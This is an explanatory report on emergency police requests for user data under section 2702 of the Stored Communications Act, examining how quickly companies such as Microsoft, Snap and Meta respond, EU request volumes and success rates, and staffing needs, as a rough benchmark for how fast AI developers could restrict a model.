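# Emergency police data requests as a benchmark for how fast governments and technology companies can act together

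## What an emergency disclosure request is and how a company handles one

An emergency disclosure request is a request by police or another public authority for a user's data, without a warrant or court order, because someone faces death or serious injury. Phone carriers, email services and social networks receive such requests, and the larger companies have a law enforcement response team to check and answer requests from public authorities. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law (18 U.S.C. 2701 to 2713), limits when providers may hand over users' communications and records, but section 2702 lets them choose to disclose data in an emergency. Because a public authority has to ask and a private company has to decide, both under time pressure, the time these requests take is a useful measure of how fast governments and technology companies can act together.

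A case document published by TDCAA, the association of Texas prosecutors, describes a Texas detective's search for an abducted child on the morning of March 4, 2021. At 9:04 a bank card transaction failed in Weatherford, Oklahoma. At 11:00 police still did not know where the child was or whether she was safe. The detective, J. Cleere, found a Facebook account that a woman, also missing, had used to post publicly the day before. Cleere knew from earlier cases that Facebook sometimes keeps data that can help police find a user, including location data and logs of IP addresses (the numbers that identify a connection to the internet). The detective therefore filled in an "exigent request form" (exigent means urgent) for the account.

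Public accounts of how a company handles a request seldom include clock times, but a lawsuit against the phone carrier Verizon produced one that does. In *Matthew Edward Alexander v. Verizon Wireless Services, L.L.C*, Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2017) recounted the facts for the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana. Around 6:30 one morning in August 2014, a fire broke out at a house in West Monroe. The owners put it out and reported it as arson at 8:45. A detective came an hour later, and they gave him the phone number of a former employee they suspected. At 3:00 p.m. the detective called Verizon's response team. The representative thought the situation met the company's guidelines and faxed him a form. He filled it in and sent it back, and Verizon sent the records at about 4:15.

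### What section 2702 permits

Section 2702 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* is a general ban with a list of exceptions. A company that offers communication or storage services to the public must not knowingly give anyone the content of users' communications, such as messages and stored files. It also must not give non-content data, such as names, IP addresses and login times, to a governmental entity. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Searching & Seizing Computers and Obtaining Electronic Evidence in Criminal Investigation Manual* tells prosecutors that a provider may give non-content records freely to anybody outside government, so section 2702 would not stop a marketing firm from obtaining a login record.

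Two of the exceptions deal with emergencies. Section 2702(b)(8) covers content and section 2702(c)(4) covers records, in nearly identical words. Each lets a provider disclose data to a "governmental entity" in an emergency. The provider must believe "in good faith" that "any person" is in "danger of death or serious physical injury" and that the authority needs the data "without delay". The data must relate to the emergency. Most of the practical questions about these requests are about what those phrases mean.

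Congress did not define "good faith", and the federal appeals courts interpret it differently. Elrod's court, like two others, asks only whether the company's conduct was objectively reasonable. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, also asks what the company actually knew. In the Louisiana case, a signed form with the detective's name, badge number and title was enough. The form had a tick beside "yes" for danger of death or serious injury, and a note that someone had set fire to a house with victims inside. The court held that Verizon had no duty to verify any of this. A state judge in the criminal case later found no urgent circumstances that excused the missing warrant, and excluded the phone records from evidence. Verizon still won its own case, because a provider's protection depends on what it could reasonably believe when it sent the data, even if a judge later finds that there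 was no emergency.

Whether police may use the data at trial is a separate constitutional question that depends on the facts. In *United States v. Torres* (FindLaw), the FBI asked Google and Verizon for location data when a five-year-old girl had been missing for more than 24 hours, and the court found that exigent circumstances justified the requests. In *United States v. Gilliam* (FindLaw), a trial court ruled that section 2702(c)(4) authorized an officer to get a suspect's GPS location from the carrier Sprint without a warrant.

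The danger must be of death or serious physical injury, but it can threaten "any person", including the user. Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* describes a request from British police in April 2021 about someone who had told a partner of a suicide attempt. The exceptions don't cover fraud or theft, however urgent. When Congress added the two emergency exceptions in 2001, both required "immediate danger". It removed the word "immediate" for content in 2002 and for records in 2006, so for more than three years the rule was stricter for records, the less sensitive data. Companies still apply a stricter test than the statute. Meta looks for an "imminent risk", and Snap's *Information for Law Enforcement* uses the phrase "imminent death or serious bodily injury".

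"Without delay" is harder to interpret. The Louisiana fire had been out for more than eight hours when the detective called, and he told Verizon he wanted to know where the suspect had been that day and did not need his current location. Elrod's court thought an emergency could still exist, and pointed to a Georgia case in which police were hunting a suspect less than a day after a double homicide. On that reading, the phrase concerns whether police need the data now and has little to do with how recently the crime happened. That reading is generous, and the state judge's ruling suggests that others would interpret the phrase more narrowly.

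The term "governmental entity" excludes private people, and Meta tells users who learn of an emergency to call the police. Section 2711 of the Act limits the term to agencies of the United States, the states and their subdivisions, so foreign police get data by other routes. They generally need a treaty request or an intergovernmental agreement to get content. The Act's ban on disclosure does not apply to them for non-content data, so an American company can provide it at its discretion. Meta's published cases include emergency disclosures to police in Colombia, Germany, New Zealand and the Philippines. European law has its own definition of an emergency and sets deadlines.

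Under both exceptions, a provider "may" disclose data. *Electronic Evidence Compliance*, a 2003 guide for providers from the U.S. Internet Service Provider Association, states that the company decides and that an emergency never creates an obligation to disclose. The association added that agencies sometimes invoked the emergency provision to avoid getting a subpoena. The Justice Department also tells its own agents that disclosure is voluntary. If a provider may not or will not disclose, agents must obtain legal process, which means a subpoena, court order or warrant that compels the company to hand over data.

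Under Section 2703, the legal document police need depends on the data they want. The Act still lets the government obtain some older content with less than a warrant, but Meta says in its *Information for law enforcement authorities* that it requires a warrant for all content. Remy, Hansen and colleagues note in *Judge, Jury… Service Provider*, a guide for prosecutors, that since a 2018 Supreme Court decision police also need a warrant to compel records of which cell towers a phone has used.

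| Data | Emergency exception | Legal process that compels it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, session times, IP address, means of payment | 2702(c)(4) | Subpoena |
| Other records, such as account logs and correspondents' addresses | 2702(c)(4) | Court order under 2703(d), or warrant |
| Cell-tower location history | 2702(c)(4) | Warrant |
| Messages, photos, stored files | 2702(b)(8) | Warrant, in the practice of companies such as Meta |

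Legal process is slower. To get a 2703(d) order, an officer must give a court specific facts showing that the data is relevant to a criminal investigation; to get a warrant, the officer must show probable cause. The company then has time to comply, which Remy and colleagues say state law usually limits to 10 to 14 days. Police can, however, require a company to preserve data immediately. Under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), a provider must preserve records for 90 days when the government asks, and the government can renew the request for another 90. A company may therefore refuse to disclose an account's data in an emergency, but it must still keep the data if police ask.

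Companies that disclose have strong protection from lawsuits. The former employee in Louisiana sued Verizon for $5 million and lost on two grounds. Section 2703(e) bars any suit against a provider for giving information in accordance with the Act. Until 2002 it covered only responses to orders, warrants, subpoenas and certifications, but Congress then extended it to voluntary disclosures that the statute authorizes. Section 2707(e) makes good-faith reliance on a statutory authorization a complete defense to any civil or criminal action. Elrod's court reasoned that these provisions should be read generously because fear of litigation would make providers less willing to help in an emergency. The Act does not penalize a provider for refusing to disclose.

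Oversight is thin. Every year the Attorney General must report to the House and Senate Judiciary Committees how many accounts the Justice Department received data from under each emergency exception. For content disclosures, the report must also summarize the basis for the disclosure when the department closed the investigation without charges. This duty doesn't cover state and local police, including the detectives in Texas and Louisiana, and nobody has to report how long a disclosure took. The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* shows no change to section 2702 since March 2018, and the 2026 text in PolicyRisk's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* still contains the reporting duty.

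### From the officer's form to the data

An emergency request goes through six stages between an officer's decision to ask and the arrival of the data: finding the company's contact, verifying the requester, triaging the request, deciding whether to disclose, pulling the data, and delivering it. In a small company, one person may handle every stage after the first.

Finding the contact is the officer's job, which includes working out which company holds useful data and which account to ask about, as Cleere did with Facebook. Snap asks for a username, but will try to find the account from a phone number or email address "with varying degrees of success". The officer then has to find out how to submit the request. Meta takes emergency requests through an online portal that requires a government email address, and warns that requests sent any other way will take longer. Apple has a separate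 email address for emergencies, according to a list of company contacts that PilonSec keeps for police. Officers often ignore these routes and just email the platform, according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Law Enforcement Response*. A standing channel, with named contacts and procedures that the government and the company have agreed in advance, removes most of this stage.

In requester verification, an analyst on the response team checks that a request comes from a real official with authority to make it. TSPA's checklist includes the agency's name, the officer's name and badge number, an email address issued by the employer, a phone number, and a mailing address that is not a post office box. Snap accepts emergency requests only from sworn officers who write from an official domain. NDTV reports that Apple's staff may also contact the officer's supervisor. In the same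 story, the security journalist Brian Krebs points out that the United States has about 18,000 police jurisdictions and no national system for these requests, so each company works out its own checks, and an intruder in one police email account can send a forged request that looks real. The law does not require verification, at least in Elrod's court, so each company decides how much time to spend on it.

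In triage the analyst separates real emergencies from the other requests, relying largely on the form. The service providers' association suggested asking what the danger of death or serious injury is and whether it is immediate, and noted that some companies had investigators answer under penalty of perjury. Verizon's form had a yes-or-no question in almost the words of the statute, a box for comments, and a certification that the contents were true and that the company could rely on them. The detective's answers let the analyst decide quickly and give the company evidence of good faith if somebody sues. TSPA advises companies to prepare the form in advance; in Louisiana the officer had to call first and wait for a fax.

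The company must decide whether to disclose data and how much. Meta says that its response team reviews every request individually, emergency or not, with support from in-house and outside lawyers, and that it produces only data "narrowly tailored" to the request. An analyst who is unsure can ask for more facts, release part of the data, or tell the officer to come back with legal process. Sometimes the company starts deciding before the officer submits the paperwork. Verizon's representative gave her view on the phone, but the company withheld the records until the completed form arrived. The court considered that order important because the situation could have changed between the call and the form.

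Retrieving the data can take seconds or be impossible. According to the Justice Department's manual, some providers keep records for months, others for hours and others not at all. Meta cannot produce the text of end-to-end encrypted messages, because only the sender's and receiver's devices can read them, but it can give police IP addresses and logs of messages and calls. Verizon sent the subscriber's identity, location information, and details of calls and texts from three days before the fire onward.

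The company's part in the search ends when it delivers the data, but police often have to keep looking. An IP address is seldom enough for police to send a patrol car, because it identifies an internet connection and the internet provider holds the street address. The officer may have to make a new request to that provider. The response team also has to decide whether to tell the user. Meta and Snap normally notify users when police request their data, but both make an exception for emergencies.

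### Measuring the speed

If the stages follow one another, the total time is their sum:

total time = finding the contact + verification + triage + decision + pulling the data + delivery

When stages overlap, for instance because one analyst extracts the logs while a colleague calls the police station, the total time is shorter. Companies should be compared by turnaround time, which runs from a company's receipt of a request to its delivery of the data. This excludes the first stage, which a company can influence only by being easy to find.

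In the Louisiana case, the measured response time depends heavily on where the clock starts. The records came an hour and a quarter after the detective's call, seven and a half hours after the owners reported the fire, and nine and three-quarter hours after the fire itself, so most of the delay came before anyone contacted the company. Verizon's own turnaround, counted from its receipt of the completed form, must have been shorter than 75 minutes, but the court's opinion does not record when the form came back. This is one request to one phone carrier in 2014, and its timing is known only because the suspect went to court.

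A company's reported response time depends on when it starts and stops the clock. It can truthfully report the time to its first reply, which may be an automatic receipt, or the time to its decision, when an analyst has approved the request but the officer has not yet received any data. Only delivery of the data helps the person in danger. A company that starts the clock after verifying the request will also look faster than one that starts when the form arrives, even if the officer waits equally long for both.

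Averages can hide the slowest responses. If a company answers nine requests in 20 minutes each and the tenth in 20 hours, the median is 20 minutes and the mean is 2 hours 18 minutes. Neither figure shows how long the family in the tenth case waited, so planners also need the slowest times and the reasons for the delays. Reports need a rule for counting refusals, which have a decision time but no delivery time. A company can report an excellent median if it leaves refusals out and restarts the clock whenever it asks for clarification.

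These figures can help people plan for AI emergencies, in which a government might need an AI developer to carry out a model restriction. A model restriction is any step that limits a deployed model, from blocking one account or capability to withdrawing the model for everyone. There are few precedents for doing this within hours. Emergency disclosure requests are routine, and trained staff, a known form and legal protection are already in place, so they give a rough idea of how long verification and the decision take when everyone has prepared. They are a weaker guide to the later stages, because extracting one user's logs is a different job from changing a product that many people are using. AI companies also receive requests for their own users' data, although it is less settled whether the Act covers conversations with a chatbot.

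The evidence that companies volunteer is a poor basis for measuring how fast they respond. Meta's case studies include an American kidnapping in November 2021, in which police used WhatsApp data to find the victim, and the rescue of a foreign traveler from a gang in India earlier that year. Each case study describes the request and the result but gives no times. Meta chose the cases, and it produced data in all of them.

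## What companies report about their own speed

Microsoft, Snap and Meta have each said how long they take to answer urgent police requests, with figures ranging from under 30 minutes to 67 minutes. They gave these figures at a sales conference, in blog posts and at a jury trial. Only one of the figures has a clear start and end point for the time measured.

### Microsoft after three terrorist attacks

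That figure dates from January 2015, after terrorists murdered journalists at the Paris offices of the satirical magazine Charlie Hebdo. Brad Smith, then Microsoft's general counsel, described the company's response that July at a conference for its business partners. According to CRN's *Microsoft's Top Lawyer Discusses Public Trust In Technology*, the FBI sent an emergency request for email accounts linked to the attack before sunrise in Seattle. Within 45 minutes, the FBI had the emails and could share them with the French authorities.

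Microsoft's own version, in *Our work to protect customers and help the law keep up*, differs a little. There the request came from the French government working with the FBI, and Microsoft responded within 45 minutes of receiving it, after determining that it was lawful. Together, the two versions show that the 45 minutes ran from when Microsoft received the request to when the FBI had the data, and so included the legal check, the retrieval and the delivery of content. Neither version gives the number of accounts.

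The FBI's involvement probably saved a lot of time. Without it, the French government would normally have had to make a treaty request through a system that Microsoft calls overburdened and sometimes "unnecessarily slow". The 45 minutes don't include the time French investigators spent finding the accounts and bringing in the FBI.

After the Paris attacks of November 2015, Microsoft received 14 requests for data about terrorist suspects, some of them still at large in France and Belgium, and responded in 30 minutes on average. Microsoft did not publish the individual times, so one of the 14 could have taken hours.

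The third figure is from the March 2017 attack in London. In Microsoft's *Responding to lawful requests*, a statement from the following week, Smith, by then the company's president, said that his team had responded in under 30 minutes to verify that the order was valid, and had provided the information. This could mean that the police had the data within 30 minutes, or that the time covers only the check.

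Smith was also describing a response to a "legal order", which he called "a proper and lawful order", rather than a voluntary disclosure. When police ask without an order, an analyst has to judge whether someone is in danger and whether the data would help. When they bring an order, the analyst mainly has to confirm that it is genuine and valid, because another authority has already made the decision. Microsoft's figure excludes the time police spent getting the order. The London figure is therefore better evidence of how fast a company can verify a document and retrieve data than of how fast it can decide for itself whether to disclose. The November 2015 figure may have the same limit, since Microsoft calls those 14 requests "lawful" without explaining whether they were orders.

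All three figures are old. Microsoft repeats them on an undated page, and the latest event on it is from June 2021. The figures cover about 16 requests in all, while eight other companies received 28,608 emergency requests from EU authorities in 2024, according to Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors.

### Snap's half hour

Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, has made a broader claim that covers all its emergency requests. It wrote that its team "usually responds within 30 minutes" in *Investing in and Expanding our Law Enforcement Operations*, a post that links to figures for the first half of 2021 as its latest. Snap repeated those words in January 2023, in *How We Work with Law Enforcement Authorities* (2023), and again that December, in a post about a training event for more than 3,300 American police officers (Snap, 2023).

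Snap's wording about emergency requests, including the 30-minute figure, did not change in about two years, although the company was changing quickly. In the earliest post, Snap also reported that its response times for police investigations had improved by 85% in a year. The unchanged emergency figure therefore looks more like a service standard than a fresh measurement.

According to the December 2023 post, Snap answered most legal process, such as subpoenas and warrants, within two to four weeks. That is roughly 670 to 1,340 times as long as the half-hour within which it usually answered emergency requests. The ratio is rough because "usually" and "most" describe different shares of the requests, and because a warrant may ask for far more data than an emergency request does. Most of the difference is probably waiting time, since no analyst works on one warrant for two weeks without a break,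 and emergency requests go to the front of the queue.

Newer figures for ordinary requests come from Europe, where the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the median time they take to carry out official orders. For orders to provide information, Snap reported a median of about 7 days in the first half of 2024 and about 12 days in the second half. Snap's *European Union* (2025) gives a median of "under 14 days" for the first half of 2025, which may be almost twice as long as a year earlier. Snap left emergency requests out of the 2025 figures, so it is unknown whether they slowed down too.

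### Meta's 67 minutes

The only recent figure for emergencies comes from trial testimony. On March 19, 2026, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, told a New Mexico jury about the website police use to request records. Requests that officers mark as emergencies can get a response in an average of 67 minutes, according to *Meta Offers Special Portal For Crime Investigators, Jury Told* (Salvatore, 2026). *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) describes Sinha as defending the company's handling of reports of child sexual abuse material.

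For emergency requests, Meta regularly reports the number of requests, the number of accounts, and the share of requests for which it produced some data, but not its response time. The average response time became public only because of a trial, as did Verizon's timing in the Louisiana arson case.

Meta's average of 67 minutes and Snap's statement that it usually responds within 30 minutes could describe the same performance. Suppose a company answers 95 of every 100 emergency requests in exactly 30 minutes and takes an average of almost 13 hours to answer the other five. It usually responds within 30 minutes, but the five slow responses raise its average to 67 minutes.

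Sergeant Benjamin Zwiebel, who deals with Meta as an investigator in the state's unit for internet crimes against children, told the same court a month earlier that the company was unhelpful in addressing cybercrimes, according to Hughes (2026), in *Meta not helpful on cybercrimes, New Mexico justice official says*. His complaint was general and does not contradict the 67-minute figure, since a company can reply quickly and still send little that an investigator can use.

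| Company | Date of the events or statement | Stated time | What the time measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | January 2015 | Within 45 minutes | Receipt of one request to delivery of emails |
| Microsoft | November 2015 | 30 minutes on average | Response to 14 requests |
| Microsoft | March 2017 | Under 30 minutes | Check of a legal order, perhaps also delivery |
| Snap | About 2021 to December 2023 | Usually within 30 minutes | Response to an emergency request |
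| Salvatore, on Meta | March 2026 | 67 minutes on average | Response to a request marked as an emergency |

Other companies describe their speed without giving police a number of minutes or hours to plan around. As of December 2020, TikTok's guidance for police recommended an online form "for the fastest response", and TikTok promised to evaluate each emergency case by case. In its *TCO Report 2026*, the chat service Discord commits to reviewing police requests "expeditiously". Discord's *How We Enforce Rules* explains what an emergency request must contain, and Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* explains what such a request is.

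### First replies and finished requests

Snap uses the word "response" for its emergency figure, as Salvatore does for Meta's, and the European reports show how much can depend on what it means. For the first half of 2025, Snap reported a median of under a minute to acknowledge receipt of information orders, which it did with an automatic message, and a median of just under 14 days to carry out the same orders. The choice between these two measures can change a company's apparent speed by a factor of about 20,000.

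Snap's emergency figure probably does not refer to an automatic receipt. In January 2023 Snap told police that a member of its team handles every request and that officers reach "a person, not a computer". A company would also have no reason to advertise 30 minutes for a message that takes seconds. But a person's first response may still be a question about the form. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, reports separate medians for the initial response and the "substantive response" in its *Government Information Requests* for the second half of 2025. It says the second is significantly longer because staff often have to go back and forth with the government that asked.

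X handles some kinds of request much faster than others. In its *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September, the median handling time for most categories of information request was between 500 and 700 hours, or about three to four weeks. For requests about the protection of minors, the medians in different EU countries ranged from 2 to 55 hours. For self-harm they were 10 and 25 hours, based on only three requests. X does not report emergencies separately, so the faster categories may include both emergency and non-emergency requests. The pattern still suggests that X prioritizes requests about children, though half of them take hours.

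X has also stated how quickly it will restrict content, which is closer to what a government would want from an AI developer than handing over data is. In its *TERREG Report 2025*, X commits to making terrorist content unavailable in the EU within one hour of a valid order, using partly automated tools. This is a commitment rather than a measured time, and X acted on only 3 accounts and 12 posts under such orders during 2025. For 14 other official removal orders, about illegal speech, public security and unsafe products, the median times ranged from 5.7 to 46.8 hours. The one-hour commitment depends on an order that names the content precisely, on tools that already exist and on a narrow legal category.

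### How far to trust the figures

Companies decide which cases to publicize, and Microsoft chose three attacks that were in the news around the world. In such cases triage takes almost no time, because the analyst already knows the emergency is real. Senior managers are paying attention, and the request may come through an agency the company knows well, such as the FBI. A rural police officer asking about a missing teenager has none of these advantages. All the cases Meta publishes ended with some disclosure, so none of them is a refusal.

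Snap's claim avoids this problem because it covers ordinary emergencies as well as famous ones, but it is much vaguer. "Usually" could mean 55% of requests or 95%, and the claim gives no maximum response time for the rest.

A quick response can also be a refusal. Eurojust found that 76% of requests from EU authorities, including non-emergency ones, succeeded in 2024, so about a quarter produced no data. A company that includes refusals in its average response time may report a shorter average, because refusing a request involves no data retrieval. The companies' disclosure statistics do not show how many requests were refused. In TikTok's *Information Requests Report* for the second half of 2022, "not disclosed" covers both requests that TikTok rejected and requests for which the police never answered its questions.

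All three companies also had reasons to appear fast. Microsoft gave its times right after describing four lawsuits against the US government, to show that it cooperates when it considers a request lawful. Snap was addressing the police, and Meta was defending itself in court. Snap and Meta also had some reason not to exaggerate, because many of the officers at Snap's training event could compare the half hour with their own experience, and a trial witness faces cross-examination. But an officer in one county sees only a few cases, and nobody outside the company can calculate the average.

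The companies could settle most of these doubts with data they probably already hold. Snap and X calculate median times for ordinary European requests, so their systems must record when a request arrives and when staff finish with it. The same records would give the median time for emergency requests and the time within which the company finishes nine out of ten. Snap's report for the second half of 2025 gives the share of emergency requests for which it produced some data. A delivery time for those requests would be more useful than any of the figures above.

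Until companies publish such times, the figures support a range only for the simplest kind of request, in which the officer names one existing account, fills in the form completely and writes from an agency that the company can check quickly. A large company with staff on duty all night can probably deliver the data 30 to 70 minutes after receiving such a request. Microsoft's 45 minutes in January 2015 is the best-supported figure in the range, because the FBI had the emails by then. A court recorded that Verizon delivered data in under 75 minutes, which is consistent with the range. The range is well under the eight hours that EU law now allows in emergencies, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026). The companies' statements do not support an estimate for requests that lack a username or come from an unfamiliar police force.

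## Request volumes, success rates and staffing

Companies publish much more about how many requests they receive than about how fast they answer them. For Europe, the fullest set of counts is in the *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025*, published in July 2026 with counts for 2024. SIRIUS is a joint project of Eurojust and Europol, the EU's police agency, and it helps investigators get data from companies abroad.

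The SIRIUS team took the counts from the transparency reports of Airbnb, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Reddit, Snap, TikTok and Yahoo. In late 2025 it also interviewed 12 companies and EuroISPA, an association of internet providers. Europol surveyed police officers and received 197 answers from EU countries, and Eurojust received 63 from prosecutors and judges.

The request counts are the most reliable evidence, because each company counts the requests it receives. They leave out Apple, Microsoft and X, which the team dropped from the sample in the previous edition. LinkedIn does not report emergency requests separately, so the emergency figures come from the other seven companies. The police survey is weaker evidence on emergencies, because only 3% of the officers said emergency requests were the type they used most.

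### Emergency requests in Europe

In 2018 EU authorities sent these companies 2,657 emergency requests. In 2024 they sent 28,608, almost eleven times as many and 32% more than in 2023. Total requests grew about 3.5-fold from 2018 to 2024, to 303,289, so the emergency share rose from 3% to 9%.

More people may be in danger on these platforms, more officers may have learned that the emergency route exists, or officers may be using it more freely. Differences between countries suggest that police habits matter a great deal. French authorities sent 19,186 of the emergency requests, about two thirds, while German authorities sent 4,595. But Germany sent far more requests of all kinds, 140,179 compared with 35,171 from France. French police marked about 55% of their requests as emergencies, compared with about 3% for German police.

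France is unlikely to have that many more emergencies than Germany, so French police probably use the emergency route for some requests that German police would send through the ordinary one. Europol and Eurojust do not explain the gap, but they note that some companies' definitions of an emergency include threats to state security or critical infrastructure and crimes involving minors, as well as danger to life.

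| Company | Emergency requests from the EU, 2024 | Share of all its EU requests | Average time between emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 21,328 | 21% | 25 minutes |
| Snap | 2,975 | 11% | 3 hours |
| Google | 2,861 | 2% | 3 hours |
| TikTok | 1,294 | 8% | 7 hours |
| Reddit | 72 | 22% | 5 days |
| Yahoo | 49 | 1% | 7 days |
| Airbnb | 29 | 1% | 13 days |

Meta received 75% of the European total, and much of that came from France. The other six companies received 7,280 emergency requests between them. Even if all of those were French, at least 11,906 French requests must have gone to Meta. That is more than 40% of the European total, so a change in French police practice could move the whole trend.

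### Counts from the United States and worldwide

Governments worldwide sent Meta 374,516 requests for user data in the first half of 2025, 16% more than in the previous half-year, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). American authorities sent 81,064 of these, of which 6%, or roughly 4,900, were emergency requests. In March 2026, Meta said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had postponed publishing the figures for the second half of 2025 until later in the year.

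Meta's summary does not give a worldwide number for emergency requests. Voronoi, a website for data graphics, puts it at about 46,000 for the first half of 2025, based on Meta's transparency data. If that is right, emergencies made up about 12% of all requests worldwide, twice their share of American requests, and the United States sent only about a tenth of the emergency requests. Facebook's *Global Government Requests Report* (2016) counted 3,016 emergency requests in half a year, about a fifteenth of Voronoi's figure, although Meta may now include more of its apps.

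One possible reason for the low American share is that American officers can serve a subpoena or warrant on Meta directly, while foreign police often need a treaty request to get content. Snap's figures for the second half of 2025 fit this explanation. Canadian authorities sent 1,597 emergency requests and 605 others, while American authorities sent 3,081 emergency requests out of 24,508 in total. But the explanation is incomplete, because German police also need treaties for content and still send few emergency requests.

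Google received 216,787 requests for user data worldwide in the second half of 2023, nearly five times as many as in the second half of 2016, according to Statista's *Number of user data requests issued to Google*. The total includes both emergency and routine requests. It excludes requests under American national security laws, which Google reports separately, according to its *Global requests for user information*.

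### What counts as success

The success rate for EU requests was 76% in 2024, up from 58% in 2018 and the highest since the series began, but more than nine in ten of those requests were not emergencies. Europol and Eurojust also relied on each company's own definition of success. Meta and Snap count a request as successful if they produced some data, so a request for messages that returned only an IP address would count. Success rates ranged from 83% at Google to 10% at Reddit.

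Snap publishes a separate rate for emergencies, which is usually lower than its rate for other requests. In the second half of 2025, the company produced some data for 67.7% of American emergency requests and 86.3% of American search warrants. The emergency rate was also lower in Germany (65.1%, against 75.2% for other requests) and France (54.5% against 67.9%). It was higher in Belgium (94.6% against 84.8%), but Belgian police sent only 74 emergency requests. The 76% average therefore probably overstates how often police get data in an emergency.

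Part of the gap exists because a warrant is compulsory and an emergency disclosure is not. Other requests fail because the company has no relevant data. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* covers the 27,412 requests for consumer data the company received in the second half of 2025. Microsoft rejected 20.6% of them and found no data for 13.0%, so about two in five unsuccessful requests failed for lack of data. Those figures cover ordinary requests, but an officer rushing to find a missing person is at least as likely to have the wrong account name.

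### Causes of refusal and delay

In the SIRIUS interviews, companies said they refuse requests when officers write to the wrong legal entity, state no valid legal basis, leave out a unique identifier, or ask for a "full dump" of an account or for data the company doesn't hold.

Requests can be delayed when officers give an identifier, such as a phone number, that matches more than one account, make a mistake in the request, ask for too much, or justify the request too weakly. The company may also need to run extra checks on an authority it doesn't know. If the user lives outside the requesting country, the company may ask for a treaty request instead, which can lengthen the wait from hours to months.

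Nearly all of these problems arise while staff are checking or deciding on the request, before anyone extracts data. A complete form from a familiar agency avoids most of them. But companies were explaining their own delays and had little reason to mention understaffed night shifts or slow internal tools. Officers listed different problems, including policies that vary between companies, partial answers and long response times.

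The Eurojust survey comes closest to measuring the speed of emergency requests. Prosecutors and judges were asked to name their three main difficulties when they contact foreign companies directly. Of those who answered, 46% had trouble finding out how and where to send the request, 17% said companies usually take too long, and 14% chose the lack of timely responses in emergencies. A survey of 63 people can't show how much time they lose finding the contact or waiting for the company.

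### Single points of contact

A single point of contact is a unit that handles a country's or police force's requests to companies. The SIRIUS team identified 43 of them, in 22 EU countries and four others. The unit knows each company's form and address, so a detective who has never written to Snap doesn't have to look them up. The company deals with the same few people each time, which makes verification quicker. Companies said they use these units to check doubtful requests and vet unfamiliar agencies, but that the units vary a lot in quality.

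Of the officers who rated the process, 80% were satisfied. However, 51% of all respondents said that their country had no such unit or that they did not know of one. Since 22 of the 27 member states have one, some of these respondents may be overlooking a service that already exists.

The statistical evidence that single points of contact help is weak. Countries with one had a success rate of 77%, and countries without one had 73%. Europol and Eurojust suggest the gap is small because police write to these companies so often that their requests have become standardized. Both averages also weight each country by its number of requests, and Germany made 54% of the requests in one group and Poland 80% in the other. The comparison is therefore mostly between Germany's 79% and Poland's 75%.

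If every country counts equally, the average success rate is about 78% with a unit and 64% without. The 64% figure averages only five countries, including Slovakia, which sent 26 requests all year, so the gap may mean less than it appears to. Neither version of the comparison shows whether the units speed up answers, though companies' descriptions suggest that is where they would help most.

### Why official response times don't fill the gap

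All these counts measure load and compliance, so a company would report the same totals whether it answered every request in ten minutes or ten days. Platforms publish median times under the Digital Services Act, but these are a poor guide to how fast they handle emergencies, as Automattic's report shows.

Automattic received 11 information requests from EU authorities in the second half of 2025. Two were about defamation, two about hateful conduct, and the rest about matters such as harassment and phishing. Only one, about terrorist activity, was of a type that often involves danger to life. Automattic did not disclose data in any of the 11 cases, so its median time to a "substantive response" measures how long it took to finish rejecting requests, including any exchanges with the authority.

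Google's published response times also cover only a small share of the requests it receives. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) lists 50 orders for user data in the first half of 2025. The median time to confirm receipt was under a day. The median time to act, or to decide not to, was 10 days for orders about YouTube and 13 days for the rest. German authorities sent 44 of the 50 orders, and 32 were about hate speech. EU authorities sent Google 146,671 requests of all kinds in 2024, or about 73,000 per half-year. At that rate, the medians cover fewer than one request in a thousand.

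Another reason is that the medians cover orders with a basis in EU or national law, which emergency requests lack. Only 5% of the officers in the SIRIUS survey said they used such orders more than any other type of request. Companies also count these orders differently, so their medians are hard to compare.

### How many people the work takes

Seven companies received 28,608 European emergency requests in 2024, an average of about 3.3 an hour. Meta received 2.4 of those an hour. If Voronoi's figure is right, Meta received about 10.6 an hour worldwide in early 2025. Snap received 6,950 emergency requests from the United States, Canada, Germany and France in the second half of 2025, or about 1.6 an hour.

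A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes 168 / 40 = 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. If each person is away for 30 of the 260 working days in a year because of leave or illness, the number rises to about 4.7, so in practice a company has to hire five people.

The number of seats depends on how long each request keeps an analyst busy, which the companies do not report. The average number of analysts at work at any moment is

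busy analysts = requests per hour × hours of work per request

If each request takes half an hour of work, which is only an assumption, Meta's 10.6 requests an hour would keep about 5.3 analysts busy. Covering that around the clock would take about 22 people, plus more to allow for leave and busy hours.

For Snap the same formula gives 0.8 of an analyst, but one analyst on duty would not be enough, because requests arrive at random and sometimes come together. In the standard queueing model, which assumes random arrivals and varying work times, requests would wait an average of about 1 hour 50 minutes before a single analyst with this load started on them. A second analyst on duty would cut the average wait to between five and six minutes. Snap says it usually responds within 30 minutes, which would be hard with one analyst on duty unless most requests take much less than half an hour of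 work.

Snap said in December 2021 that its law enforcement team had grown by 74% in a year and worked 24 hours a day, seven days a week. The team also handles subpoenas and warrants, and Snap did not give its headcount or say how many of the new people worked on emergencies.

Snap's *Law Enforcement Response Specialist*, an undated job advertisement, describes staff who process legal requests and join an on-call rotation, including some weekends, for emergency requests and internal escalations. With 38 or more emergency requests a day, being on call probably means working a shift rather than waiting at home with a phone. The advertised base salary in the most expensive locations was $58,000 to $87,000, so staffing one seat around the clock would cost roughly $244,000 to $365,000 a year in base pay, excluding benefits, managers and lawyers.

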